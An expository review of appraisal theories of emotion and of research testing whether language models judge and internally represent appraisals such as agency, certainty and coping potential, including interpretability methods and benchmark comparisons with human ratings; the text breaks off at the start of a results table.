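# Do language models represent emotions in the way appraisal theories describe?

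## What do appraisal theories claim, and how can a model's internals be read?

Appraisal theories hold that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates, or appraises, an event, including whether it matters to their goals, who caused it, and whether they can cope with it. The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus founded the approach in the 1960s, and in the 1980s several others developed versions that made specific predictions about which appraisals go with which emotion. The main competing theories are based on a few inborn emotions, on pleasantness and intensity, or on learned concepts.

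Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a vast body of human writing, much of it about people who are angry, ashamed or afraid. Researchers with access to a model can test whether it identifies the emotion of a character in a story through evaluations like the ones appraisal theorists describe, since they can inspect and alter every number it computes. Three claims are easily confused here. The first is that a model represents anger, meaning that something in its internal numbers varies with whether a passage involves anger. The second is that this representation causes the model to act as an angry person would. The third is that the model feels anger, which evidence of representation or behaviour would not show.

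### The evaluation, not the event

*The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) reports how more than 3,000 working adults in different countries expected to feel if they overheard two friends at a party saying unpleasant things about them. People could pick more than one emotion. Anger was the most common answer, at 42.8%, but 38.3% expected sadness, 23.8% contempt and 14.2% good humour, and a few chose worry, shame, guilt or fear. Appraisal theorists explain this spread by how each person interprets the remarks, whether as malice, the end of a friendship or a joke. A theory that tied emotions to kinds of event would have trouble explaining it.

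Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, state the general claim that the relation between events and emotions varies, while the relation between appraisals and emotions is stable. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, go further and call the link a law, by which two people who make the same appraisals will have the same emotion, whatever their circumstances. An appraisal always relates an event to somebody's concerns, which include needs, attachments, values and current goals, so a farmer may appraise rain as good while someone planning a picnic appraises it as bad.

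According to Moors and colleagues, a person may work out an appraisal step by step, or a situation may call up an evaluation the person stored earlier, and most of this happens quickly and outside awareness. Appraisal is only one part of an emotion. It changes the person's readiness to act, bodily state, facial and vocal expression, and conscious feeling, and those changes feed back into further appraisal. A language model has no body, so it could have counterparts to at most some of these parts: the appraisals, the emotion that follows from them, and perhaps a tendency to act.

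### From Arnold to Scherer

The idea that thoughts cause emotions goes back at least to Aristotle, who defined anger as the belief that someone has unfairly slighted us, together with pain and a wish for revenge. Arnold gave the idea a modern form. *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective* (Reisenzein, 2006) describes Arnold's view that an emotion needs two beliefs about its object. To be glad that Schmidt won the election, for example, you must believe that Schmidt won and judge that this is good for you. Arnold sorted emotions along three dimensions: whether the object is good or bad for the person, whether it is present or still only possible, and how easy it is to attain, keep or avoid. For example, joy concerns something good that is present and easy to keep, while fear concerns something bad that has not happened yet and looks too difficult to cope with.

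Lazarus divided appraisal into two kinds. Primary appraisal evaluates whether the person has a stake in what is happening, and secondary appraisal evaluates the person's options for dealing with it. Smith and Lazarus split primary appraisal into two components, the relevance of the event to one's motives and its congruence with them. They split secondary appraisal into four: who deserves the credit or blame, whether one can act on the situation, whether one can adjust to it emotionally, and whether one expects it to change. Together, these evaluations form what they call a core relational theme, a summary of the harm or benefit at stake. Blaming another person produces anger, blaming oneself produces guilt, an ambiguous threat produces anxiety, and an irrevocable loss produces sadness.

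Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, distinguishes knowledge (beliefs about how things are) from appraisal (an evaluation of what those facts imply for one's own well-being). Emotion requires knowledge, but knowledge alone doesn't produce it. Someone can know who caused an accident and feel indifferent, and would get angry only if they had a stake in it. So a language model could accurately track who did what in a story and still contain nothing that counts as appraisal. For that, it would also have to relate those facts to what someone in the story wants.

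Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth took a more empirical approach. In 1985 they proposed eight dimensions, asked people to rate remembered emotional episodes on them, and found that the ratings reduced to six, as they recount in *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988): pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, human agency (whether oneself or someone else was responsible) and situational control (whether a person or circumstances were responsible). Ira Roseman, working at about the same time, put most weight on whether an event fits one's motives and on who caused it. His dimensions are continuous but have anchor points, so a finite number of combinations yields a finite number of distinct emotions.

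The most detailed scheme is Klaus Scherer's component process model, in which a person runs through a series of checks in a fixed order. *Conscious experience and emotion*, a 2026 paper, phrases the four main checks as questions: how relevant is the event to me, what does it imply for my well-being and goals, how well can I cope with or adjust to the consequences, and what does it mean for my self-concept and for social norms? Each check has parts. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* reproduces a profile table from Scherer's group with sixteen rows, from suddenness to compatibility with external standards. Each row gives a predicted value for each of fourteen emotions, or "open" where any value will do. Moors and colleagues note that other appraisal theorists find the fixed order too restrictive.

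The theorists also disagree about how appraisals produce the rest of an emotional response. Lazarus holds that appraisals first combine into a pattern, which determines the emotion, and that the emotion then determines the rest of the response. Scherer and Ellsworth hold that each appraisal can affect the rest of the response directly, without needing a representation of "anger" in between. *The CODA Model* treats this as the difference between discrete and dimensional appraisal theories. In a language model, the first view implies that appraisals should influence the output through an emotion representation, while the second implies that they could bypass it.

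Across these theories, eight dimensions recur often enough to serve as a common list:

- Novelty is how sudden, unfamiliar or unpredictable the event is.
- Pleasantness is how agreeable something is in itself, apart from anyone's plans.
- Goal relevance is how much the event matters to the goals of the one appraising it.
- Goal congruence is whether the event helps or obstructs those goals. It can come apart from pleasantness: chocolate is pleasant to someone on a diet, and still unwelcome.
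- Agency is who or what the person holds to have caused the event: oneself, another person or circumstances. Some authors prefer "accountability". Smith and Lazarus mean something stricter by that word, since a clerk who causes harm because the job leaves no choice may escape the blame.
- Certainty is how sure the person is about what is happening or what will come of it.
- Coping potential is how far one judges oneself able to control the event or adjust to it.
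- Compatibility with norms is whether the event, or the conduct behind it, meets one's own standards and those of other people.

Not every theory uses all eight dimensions. Lazarus leaves out novelty and pleasantness and treats norms as one more kind of goal. Roseman also leaves out pleasantness. In practice, researchers can measure the dimensions with simple questions. In *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, Scherer (1997) asked people in 37 countries, for example, whether they had expected the situation and who they thought was responsible for it. A researcher could ask a chatbot the same questions.

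### A deleted report

Someone might discover at eleven in the evening that the only copy of a report due the next morning has vanished from the shared drive. The event is sudden, matters a great deal, and gets in the way of what the person wants. Those three appraisals stay constant in this example, while the person's appraisal on the other dimensions varies.

| Emotion | What the person thinks | Agency | Certainty | Coping potential | Norms |
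|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | "A colleague deleted it without asking." | Another person | High: it is gone | Fairly high: I can confront them | The colleague broke one |
| Guilt | "I deleted it, and the whole team needs it." | Oneself | High: it is gone | Open | I fell short of my own |
| Sadness | "The disk failed. Months of work are lost." | Circumstances | High: it is gone | Very low: nothing will bring it back | Open |
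| Fear | "There may be a backup. If not, I could lose my job." | Open | Low: it could go either way | Low: it is out of my hands | Open |

All four emotions in the table are unpleasant and have the same values for goal relevance and goal congruence, so a person or model that registered only how bad the situation is could not tell them apart. Agency separates anger from guilt, coping potential separates anger from sadness, and certainty separates fear from the other three. An experimenter can therefore write four versions of the story that differ in a few words and predict how the emotion should shift.

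The table combines several theories, which disagree on some cells. Smith and Lazarus classify guilt as obstructing one's goals, which fits the story of the deleted report. Scherer predicts low goal hindrance for guilt, and later suggests that this is because people often do the things they feel guilty about to satisfy some need. The theories also differ on fear. Ellsworth and Smith predict marked uncertainty, and the table follows them. *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* lists the bad outcome as highly probable in fear, and as moderately probable and less urgent in anxiety. A study that scores a model against a single appraisal profile of guilt or fear is therefore choosing one theory over others, and a mismatch may reflect that choice.

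### The rival theories

Theories of basic emotions claim that people inherit a small set of emotions, each with its own mechanism. William McDougall proposed an early version in 1908. In Reisenzein's paraphrase, each emotion is a module with a detector, which monitors incoming information for one recurrent problem such as danger or contamination, and a reaction program, which produces a matching impulse, bodily response and feeling. Paul Ekman, Carroll Izard and Silvan Tomkins later developed the idea under the name of affect programs, and their followers cite as evidence facial expressions that people recognise across cultures. Someone who applied this view to a language model would look for a separate representation of each basic emotion, such as anger or fear, that switches on as a unit and shares few parts with the others. Finding a distinct representation of anger would not by itself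 favour this view, because the appraisal theorists Smith and Lazarus also believe that a preprogrammed response follows once the appraisal is complete. The theories disagree about what activates the anger representation, and in particular about whether changing only who caused the event in a story turns guilt into anger.

The circumplex, which James Russell proposed in 1980, describes emotional states by two numbers, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). Plotted on these axes, emotion words fall roughly in a circle, with excitement on the pleasant, active side and gloom opposite. Anger and fear lie close together because both are unpleasant and agitated. If a model's emotion representations fit the circumplex, two directions would account for most of the differences among them, and little of substance would remain once those directions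 were removed. Appraisal theorists accept that valence exists but think it is several things at once. *Levels of Valence* describes a "multifaceted" valence, in which the pleasantness of a thing and its bearing on one's goals are separate evaluations. Both camps therefore expect a strong valence axis in a model, but they disagree about whether agency, certainty and coping potential add anything to it.

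Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion denies that anger or fear has a fixed signature in the brain or body. It holds that the brain makes sense of diffuse bodily feeling by applying concepts learned from language and culture, and that an instance of anger is whatever the concept "anger" groups together on that occasion. In this theory, appraisals describe what an episode of anger is like but don't produce it. A follower of Barrett would expect a model's emotion representations to vary considerably with context and reflect the usage of the language it learned from, with no single pattern common to every case of anger. This theory is harder to rule out for language models than for people, because models get their concepts of emotion from language. A close match between a model's appraisals and its emotion words might show only that English speakers talk about anger in terms of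 blame. Telling these possibilities apart requires intervening on the model's computation as well as observing it.

### How a language model computes

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are usually short words or fragments of longer ones. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

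Inside, the model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer does two things. An operation called attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the list for "it" can come to carry information about the report mentioned before. A small network then transforms each list separately. In the usual design a layer does not overwrite the list but adds its results to it. If $h_\ell$ is the list for one token on entering layer $\ell$, then

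$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the small network. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list at one layer for one token is an activation, and a model with 40 layers that processes a 100-token story produces 4,000 of them. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for what comes next.

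In the chatbots discussed here, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers looking for appraisals have to choose carefully which tokens to examine. In "the report was deleted by a colleague", for example, the activation at "deleted" cannot yet reflect who did it. The layers also run in a fixed order, so researchers can ask something like Scherer's question about sequence by testing whether information about goal relevance appears at an earlier layer than information about norms.

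Activations are lists of numbers, so we can treat them as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in that space, and the more of the property the text has, the further its activation lies along the direction. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to an emotion concept, and an appraisal vector is a direction that corresponds to an appraisal dimension. To find the vector for guilt, researchers commonly average the activations over many stories about guilt and subtract the average over stories about other emotions.

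### Probes, patching and steering

A linear probe tests whether a property can be read off the activations at all. Suppose people have rated a thousand stories for how far the main character was responsible for what happened. The researcher runs the stories through the model, saves the activation at, say, the last token in layer 20, and fits a weight to each of its numbers so that the weighted sum

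$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to the human ratings. The test is how well the same weights predict the ratings of stories the probe has never encountered. Keeping the probe this simple is deliberate, because a more powerful one could work out the answer on its own from raw information about the words. Even so, a good score has limits. The probe may have latched on to a give-away such as the word "blame", and the model may carry the information without ever using it.

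Activation patching gets at use. Take two sentences that differ in one name: "Ann's report is gone because Tom deleted it. Ann feels" and "Ann's report is gone because Ann deleted it. Ann feels". A competent model should lean towards "angry" after one and "guilty" after the other. The researcher runs both and saves the activations from the Tom version. Then the researcher runs the Ann version again, but at one chosen token and layer substitutes the activation from the Tom version, and lets the model finish the calculation. Let $D$ be the log-probability of "angry" minus that of "guilty". The effect of the patch is

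$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Ann}}}{D_{\text{Tom}} - D_{\text{Ann}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the patch alone carried the answer all the way over to anger. Patching the name itself at the very first layer is uninformative, since it amounts to swapping the word. The useful result is where else, later in the text and higher in the stack, a single replacement does the job. A patch does carry over everything in the activation, however, including facts about Tom that have nothing to do with blame.

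Steering is narrower. The researcher adds a chosen vector $v$ to the model's activations while it runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches how the output changes as the strength $\alpha$ goes up or down. If $v$ is an appraisal vector for agency and adding it moves the model's answer from guilt to anger, with the text left as it was, that is the kind of causal evidence appraisal theory calls for. The method has its own traps. A large $\alpha$ pushes the activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, and almost any vector will disturb the output if it is long enough, so a careful study compares the result with random vectors of the same length. The vector may also be impure. One built from stories of blame probably contains some anger to begin with, in which case steering with it shows only that anger leads to anger.

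### Pretraining and the Assistant

Chatbots acquire their abilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes vast amounts of text, and its weights are adjusted to better predict each next token. The model learns to continue any text it receives, such as a love letter, a court record or a forum argument, but it doesn't gain a character of its own. Some representation of anger makes it easier to predict what an angry person will write next. Most of what a model contains about human emotion probably comes from pretraining.

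In the later stage, the developer trains the model to answer as one character, called the Assistant. The developer first trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, then rewards responses that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. This training can change which emotions the Assistant expresses, and how strongly, without removing what the model learned about emotions in general. If the developer rewards calm, cheerful replies, the Assistant will report being calm and cheerful. Its statements about its own state are therefore weak evidence of what its activations contain.

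It can also be unclear whose emotion a representation concerns. While a chatbot discusses the deleted report, its activations may reflect the anger of the user who lost it, the guilt of the colleague the user describes, or an evaluation of how the conversation is going for the Assistant. A probe that detects anger does not distinguish among these possibilities unless the researcher writes test stories in which the characters' emotions differ.

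## How well does appraisal theory describe people, and what tests does it set for a model?

Appraisal theory is a useful standard for language models only to the extent that it describes people accurately. Most of the human evidence comes from asking people about their emotions, and it broadly supports the theory. Emotions differ in the appraisals that go with them, mostly in the predicted direction, but the links are far from strict.

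### Recalled emotions

In a 1985 study, Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions, including happiness, pride and boredom, and rate them on the appraisal dimensions. The ratings differed systematically between emotions. People held themselves responsible when they felt shame or guilt, and someone else responsible when they felt anger. Fear and surprise came with the most uncertainty. Circumstances seemed to people to control what happened when they felt sad, whereas a person seemed to be in control when they felt angry. People remembered anger, sadness, frustration and contempt as about equally unpleasant, so pleasantness alone could not have separated these four emotions.

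The study was small and relied on memory. Roseman, Spindel and Jose observe that it relates patterns of appraisal to emotions, but not necessarily as their causes. Someone who remembers being angry may have looked for a person to blame only after the anger began.

Hundreds of similar studies followed. Yeo and Ong (2024), in *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, pooled 2,634 effect sizes from 309 of them, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Of the links that earlier authors had predicted, 75% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures share, so a typical predicted appraisal accounts for about 11% of the differences in how strongly people report an emotion, though several appraisals together would account for more.

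Their figures for anger and fear show what appraisals add to pleasantness. An asterisk marks correlations that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Appraisal | Correlation with anger | Correlation with fear |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is pleasant | −.42 | −.40 |
| It matters to my goals | .25 | .27 |
| I can cope with the problem | −.24 | −.23 |
| I have control over it | −.12 | −.30 |
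| Others are responsible | .37 | .07* |
| I am responsible | .05* | .22 |
| It is fair | −.39 | −.20 |
| I am certain what is happening | −.16* | −.28 |

Agency distinguishes the two emotions most clearly, followed by fairness, while pleasantness, goal relevance and coping are almost identical for both. Across 14 studies, angry people do not feel certain, contrary to Smith and Ellsworth's prediction. Anger, like fear, is also stronger in people who feel less able to cope, although some theorists expect an angry person to feel able to confront the offender. Hope goes with certainty (.27) where theorists had predicted uncertainty, so a model that reproduced the predicted profile of hope would match the theory better than it matched people.

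The studies behind these averages also differ widely. For anger and the responsibility of others, Yeo and Ong estimate that the true correlation has a mean of .37 and a standard deviation of .24 across studies, so the link must be strong in some settings and almost absent in others.

### Stories about other people

These studies mostly concern a person's own feelings, while a language model reading a story has to work out somebody else's. The closest human comparison is Skerry and Saxe's *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (2015). They wrote 200 short stories, each meant to convey one of 20 emotions through the situation alone. In one, an airline loses Caitlin's camping gear, keeps her waiting at the airport for two nights and then refuses to compensate her. Readers choosing among the 20 labels picked the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared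 with the 5% expected from guessing.

Another 250 people rated the stories from 1 to 10. Some answered appraisal questions (38 in all), such as whether someone caused the situation intentionally. The others rated valence and arousal, and how strongly the character felt each of six basic emotions. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the ratings for each of the three theories and tested it on stories it had not seen. With the appraisal ratings, it named the right emotion 57% of the time, close to the 65% that people achieved. It was less accurate with the ratings for either of the other theories, though the evidence for this difference was weaker for basic emotions (p = .031) than for valence and arousal (p < .001).

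Twenty-two people read the same stories in a brain scanner. To compare the theories, Skerry and Saxe measured how far apart each pair of emotions lay in the ratings and in the patterns of brain activity, then correlated the two sets of distances. This comparison involves no fitting, so a set of 38 questions has no automatic advantage over a set of two. In the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, the average correlation was .08 for appraisals, .06 for valence and arousal, .05 for basic emotions and .02 for counts of the words in the stories. These correlations are tiny, partly because one person's scan is noisy, but the appraisal questions did reliably better than every alternative there and in a neighbouring region. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, however, word counts correlated best with brain activity.

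The result counts against the idea that emotions vary only in valence and arousal, but not against valence itself, because the appraisal questions included pleasantness and consistency with goals. As with a linear probe on a model, the brain data show that a region carries information organised like appraisals, but not whether the person uses it to infer the emotion. Skerry and Saxe add that a list of ratings ignores the order of events. Eating a whole cake and then vowing to diet feels different from vowing first and eating afterwards.

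### Is the link true by definition?

Critics object that the meanings of emotion words nearly guarantee much of this evidence. If "guilt" partly means feeling bad about something one has done, then finding that guilty people hold themselves responsible reveals nothing about what produces guilt. Emotion words do carry this kind of content. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* describes their meanings with features that include evaluations of an event, bodily reactions and expressions. People can report which features go with an emotion word without feeling anything at the time.

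A quarter of the predicted links between appraisals and emotions failed to reach significance, and even guilt and one's own responsibility correlate at only .41. This is some evidence that the links aren't true by definition, since definitions don't have exceptions. The evidence is limited, though, because crude rating scales would lower the measured correlation even if a link were perfect.

Experiments address the objection more directly. Smith and Lazarus had people imagine themselves in a scenario designed to produce the appraisals for anger or sadness, then continued the story to produce the appraisals for anger, guilt, fear or sadness. The emotions people reported largely matched the intended appraisals for anger, guilt and fear. Support was weaker for sadness, partly because the story had not changed the appraisals as intended. However, people who imagine a scenario may report what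 they believe they would feel, and Scherer and Moors warn that imagination and recall can activate people's beliefs about how appraisals and emotions go together. *Appraisals cause experienced emotions* avoids this problem by altering appraisals of events that people actually experienced. How much joy, relief and hope they felt depended on whether an event concerned gaining something pleasant or avoiding something unpleasant, and on whether its outcome was certain, though the results supported only some of the predictions.

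Yeo and Ong compared experiments with purely correlational studies. The link between anger and the responsibility of others was .40 in 43 correlational studies and not significantly lower in six experiments. The link between anger and goal relevance was .32 in correlational studies but roughly zero in experiments. This comparison can't establish the direction of influence between appraisals and emotions, because some of the experiments induced an emotion and then measured appraisals.

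Appraisals probably do cause some of the differences between emotions, and the evidence is strongest for agency, but shared word meanings inflate the correlations by an unknown amount. Parkinson warns in *Journeys to the Center of Emotion* that emotions may also have other causes, and that a theorist who insists appraisal drives all of them ends up either stretching "appraisal" to cover every cause or narrowing "emotion" to exclude the awkward cases. Research on models has the same problem if any internal information that predicts an emotion counts as an appraisal. No result could then count against the theory, so researchers need to choose the dimensions beforehand.

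### Order and individual differences

Scherer claims that people check relevance, implications, coping and norms in that order. This is hard to test because, according to *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, his model also lets the conclusion at each step influence the other checks. A late change in an appraisal would therefore not refute his theory. Brain-scan studies like Skerry and Saxe's cannot show the order of the checks, because they average the activity over each story.

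Evidence on the simpler question of whether appraisals precede feelings is mixed. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* reports repeated ratings from people in daily life. After they appraised an event as advantageous, or as one they could cope with emotionally, they felt more pleasant at the next rating. Appraising an event as more relevant did not raise their arousal, although the researchers had expected it to. Blaming an event on someone else preceded more pleasant, calmer feelings, contrary to what a study of anger would suggest. A fair test of a model should therefore require some appraisals to come before the emotion, but not Scherer's full sequence.

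People also appraise the same event very differently, and some of these differences are stable. In *Evidence for the Existence of Emotion Dispositions*, Scherer attributes lasting emotional tendencies to appraisal biases, such as a habit of blaming oneself or others. A review of 15 studies, *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, found the most evidence for neuroticism and extraversion. Appraisal theorists can reply that they predict this, since they tie emotions to appraisals rather than events.

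Appraisal theories have more trouble accounting for variation within a single emotion. In *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, people rated how responsible someone else was for episodes of six emotions. The mean was higher for anger (5.82) than for fear (3.08), as expected, but the standard deviation for fear was 2.81, nearly as large as its mean. Only some frightening episodes involve a culprit, so fear has no single profile, at least on agency.

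### Four tests

The human evidence suggests four conditions for saying that a language model fits appraisal theory:

1. Researchers can read appraisals from the model, through its answers or its activations, on text it has not met before.
2. The appraisals separate emotions that valence and arousal leave together, such as anger and fear.
3. Changing an appraisal changes the emotion the model infers, in the way the theory predicts, and the model computes the appraisal first.
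4. The appraisals concern the model's own situation, and not only the situation of a person it reads about.

A model could pass test 1 just by learning what words mean. In its training text, "furious" turns up near accusations and "guilty" near apologies. Given a story that calls a woman furious, the model can infer that she blames somebody, but this goes from emotion to appraisal, while the theory goes from appraisal to emotion. Deleting the emotion words helps only partly, because the model may recognise a stock situation, classify it as anger and infer blame from that. Comparing different cases of fear is a better check. A probe for agency should give different readings for someone frightened by a mugger and someone frightened by a storm. If every frightening story gets the same reading, the probe has probably found the emotion rather than the appraisal. Researchers can also test, as Skerry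 and Saxe did, whether the appraisals do better than a simple word count.

According to the meta-analysis, goal relevance and the ability to cope do not separate anger from fear in people, so test 2 must rely mostly on agency and fairness to distinguish them. Researchers should score the model on stories that were not used to fit it, because a larger set of dimensions will always fit the original stories at least as well as a smaller one.

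Test 3 answers the objection about word meanings, and Smith and Lazarus's unfolding scenarios are a good template for it. A researcher can reuse the first section's example of the deleted report and change only who deleted it, or leave the text unchanged and steer the model with an appraisal vector for agency. In either case, the researcher must check that the intended appraisal changed, which is where the sadness scenarios fell short, and that the others stayed mostly the same. The resulting emotion must be the predicted one, not just a different one. The requirement that appraisal comes first guards against a model that infers "anger" early and derives the blame from it. Information about blame should appear at an earlier layer or token than the emotion, and removing that information should weaken the model's inference of the emotion. Using more than one method is also worthwhile, because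 *A Multiple Method Analysis of Appraisal-Emotion Relationships* found, for sympathy, anger and guilt between groups of people, that the appraisals that seem to characterise an emotion depend on the experimental design and the statistics.

A model that passed the first three tests would infer what people feel from what happened to them and what they wanted, in roughly the way appraisal theorists describe. That would be a substantial finding about how it understands stories. But Skerry and Saxe's readers could make the same inferences about Caitlin even though the goals at stake were hers, not theirs. Lazarus's distinction between knowledge and appraisal applies here, because a reader can know precisely why Caitlin is angry without caring about what happened to her.

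Test 4 adds the requirement that the model internally evaluate its own situation relative to its goal. Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program, and every attempt fails. To pass, the model would have to represent that its task is going badly. If the developer had instead asked it to demonstrate that the program cannot be repaired, it should represent the same failures as progress. This evaluation must also be distinct from the model's estimate of how the developer feels. Passing would show that the model evaluates its own circumstances, but not whether it feels anything about them.

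This test has an ambiguity that does not arise for people. A chat model has learned to write the part of the Assistant, so it may track how things go for the Assistant in the same way it does for Caitlin, as a character in the text. Researchers could investigate this by giving the model a story about another programmer with the same task and the same failures, then comparing the activations with those from the model's own attempts. If the two match throughout, the model may be applying its knowledge of people to the Assistant as it would to any other character.

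## Can models judge appraisals as well as people do?

The most direct way to test whether a model can judge appraisals is to show it someone's account of an event and ask it the questions psychologists ask people, such as who was responsible and how much control the person had. Researchers then compare its answers with human ratings. The best models are now about as accurate by this measure as an individual human reader. That is a low standard, because human readers often misjudge how the person saw the event.

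### The first studies

Yongsatianchot, Torshizi and Marsella (2023), in *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, gave three OpenAI models a clinical questionnaire about 18 stressful situations that unfold in stages. People who fill it in report more control over a conflict, such as criticism from a colleague, than over a loss, and less control as the situation gets worse. GPT-4's ratings of control fell over time, as people's do, but did not differ between conflicts and losses. All three models rated control lower than people did. Tak and Gratch (2023), in *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on people's written memories of their own experiences. Both models agreed significantly with the writers on appraisals, but had trouble predicting how strongly people would feel and how they would cope.

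*Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) used 241 Reddit posts about Covid-19. On a nine-point scale, ChatGPT's ratings differed from the human ratings by 1.69 points on average, while two trained annotators differed from each other by 1.73. Yet ChatGPT's rank correlation with the human ratings was only .39, compared with .50 between the annotators, and the best of five open models reached .23. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) used 1,280 artificial test items, many of which specified what a character wanted and how much control the character felt. Given those facts and the outcome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the emotion participants chose most often 62% of the time, and individual participants did so 64% of the time. Some later work, such as the CoRE benchmark in *Do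 Machines Think Emotionally?* (2025), examines how a model's appraisals fit together, while other studies still measure accuracy against people.

### Writers and readers

A model's accuracy in judging appraisals depends on whose appraisal counts as correct. The person who lived through an event knows how it seemed to them, but a reader can only infer this from the text. In *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, Tak and Gratch (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of both groups.

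The researchers began with Skerry and Saxe's 200 stories, which have ratings only from readers. For ten appraisals, the correlation between GPT-4's average rating and the readers' average ranged from .53 (whether the event had already happened) to .95 (pleasantness). A classifier trained on GPT-4's ten ratings named the intended emotion 94.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for one trained on the readers' ratings. That gap probably exaggerates GPT-4's ability. GPT-4 rated every story eight times and its ratings varied little, so if ratings of the same story ended up in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have recognised the story.

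Their second study used 1,200 accounts from the crowd-enVENT collection. For each account, the writer and five readers had rated 21 appraisals. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Appraisal | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | .81 | .80 | .91 |
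| Own responsibility | .68 | .66 | .78 |
| Someone else's responsibility | .60 | .59 | .75 |
| Own control | .48 | .43 | .58 |
| Goal relevance | .47 | .43 | .67 |
| Control by chance | .41 | .30 | .43 |
| Acceptance of the consequences | .12 | .12 | .08 |

GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on every appraisal but the last. It also had difficulty with much the same appraisals as the readers did. For example, whether someone could live with the consequences of an event depends heavily on the person, and a short account seldom reveals it.

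*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) used the same accounts with the target emotion words masked. GPT-4's average error was 1.45 points on a five-point scale, slightly better than a single reader's 1.57. But a majority vote of five readers had an error of 0.99, lower than the 1.12 for a majority vote of five GPT-4 answers. Different readers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in a vote, while a model asked five times tends to repeat the same ones.

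### Blame and control

A model can have good average accuracy and still be weak on the appraisals that separate one negative emotion from another. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wrote 432 vignettes about two people who have agreed to cooperate and may betray each other, such as game-show contestants who can split a prize or try to steal it. They varied the outcome, whether the main character considered it fair, and whom the character held accountable. Four models then chose among six emotions. The models chose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts in 52% to 58% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing. The strength of the emotions they inferred depended on the outcome and on fairness, but depended little on accountability. Gemma 7B rated the character as very angry whenever the vignette mentioned unfairness, even if the outcome was good.

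Yeo and Jaidka also reversed the task by stating the emotion and asking for the appraisals. All four models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini) distinguished emotions by goal conduciveness, another name for goal congruence. For example, o3-mini rated joy two points higher than anger. Llama 3.1's ratings of the character's own accountability and of the other person's did not differ significantly between emotions. The other three models' accountability ratings did differ, but these models did not reliably pair each emotion with the kind of blame the theory predicts, such as blaming someone else when angry and oneself when regretful.

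These scores need some caution because the correct answers come from theory, and people may not agree with them. For scenarios about safety and expectedness, Gandhi and colleagues found that individual participants agreed with the majority's choice of emotion 69% of the time, while the theory's label matched that choice only 41% of the time. Another reason for caution is that three of Yeo and Jaidka's four models were small.

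Larger models also have trouble judging control. *Aware Yet Biased* (Tak, Gratch and Scherer, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 on 5,636 autobiographical accounts in English, French and German. *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (Tak, 2025) reports that the models' appraisals were close to the writers' overall but nearly random on control and power. A second study looked for consistent bias in the ratings and found that both models appraised situations as a person might who is agreeable and emotionally competent but feels powerless, dissatisfied with life and doubtful of their own abilities.

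This bias is in how the models judge the writer's situation, so it isn't evidence that the models themselves feel powerless. Yongsatianchot and colleagues had similarly found that three OpenAI models rated control lower than people did. A chatbot with this bias might lead distressed users to think they can do less about a problem than they really can. Tak and colleagues added personality information to the prompt, but this reduced the bias inconsistently and affected the two models differently.

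### CAREBench

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed of these comparisons in *CAREBench*. They collected 1,000 stories from people in Britain and the United States about a recent event that had affected them emotionally. A chatbot asked guiding questions and assembled the answers into a story of about 95 words, which the participant could correct. The participant then answered an open question about each of five appraisal dimensions (for example, "Did you feel like you were in control? Why?"). After that, they rated 22 statements, such as "Someone else is responsible for this situation," from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and chose any number of emotions from ten positive and ten negative groups. For 500 of the stories, five observers each read the text and answered the same questions the way they thought the participant would.

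Six models did the same task as the observers. Two were general commercial models, two were smaller open models, and two were open models with extra training on emotional material. Of the last two, PsyLLM was trained on artificial counselling dialogues and EmoLLaMA on tasks such as rating sentiment. In the table, the appraisal error measures the distance from the writer's own ratings, so lower is better. The label scores, known as F1, combine the share of chosen emotions that were right with the share of the writer's emotions that the observer or model found. A perfect score is 1.

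| | Appraisal error | Positive emotion labels | Negative emotion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | .389 | .615 | .564 |
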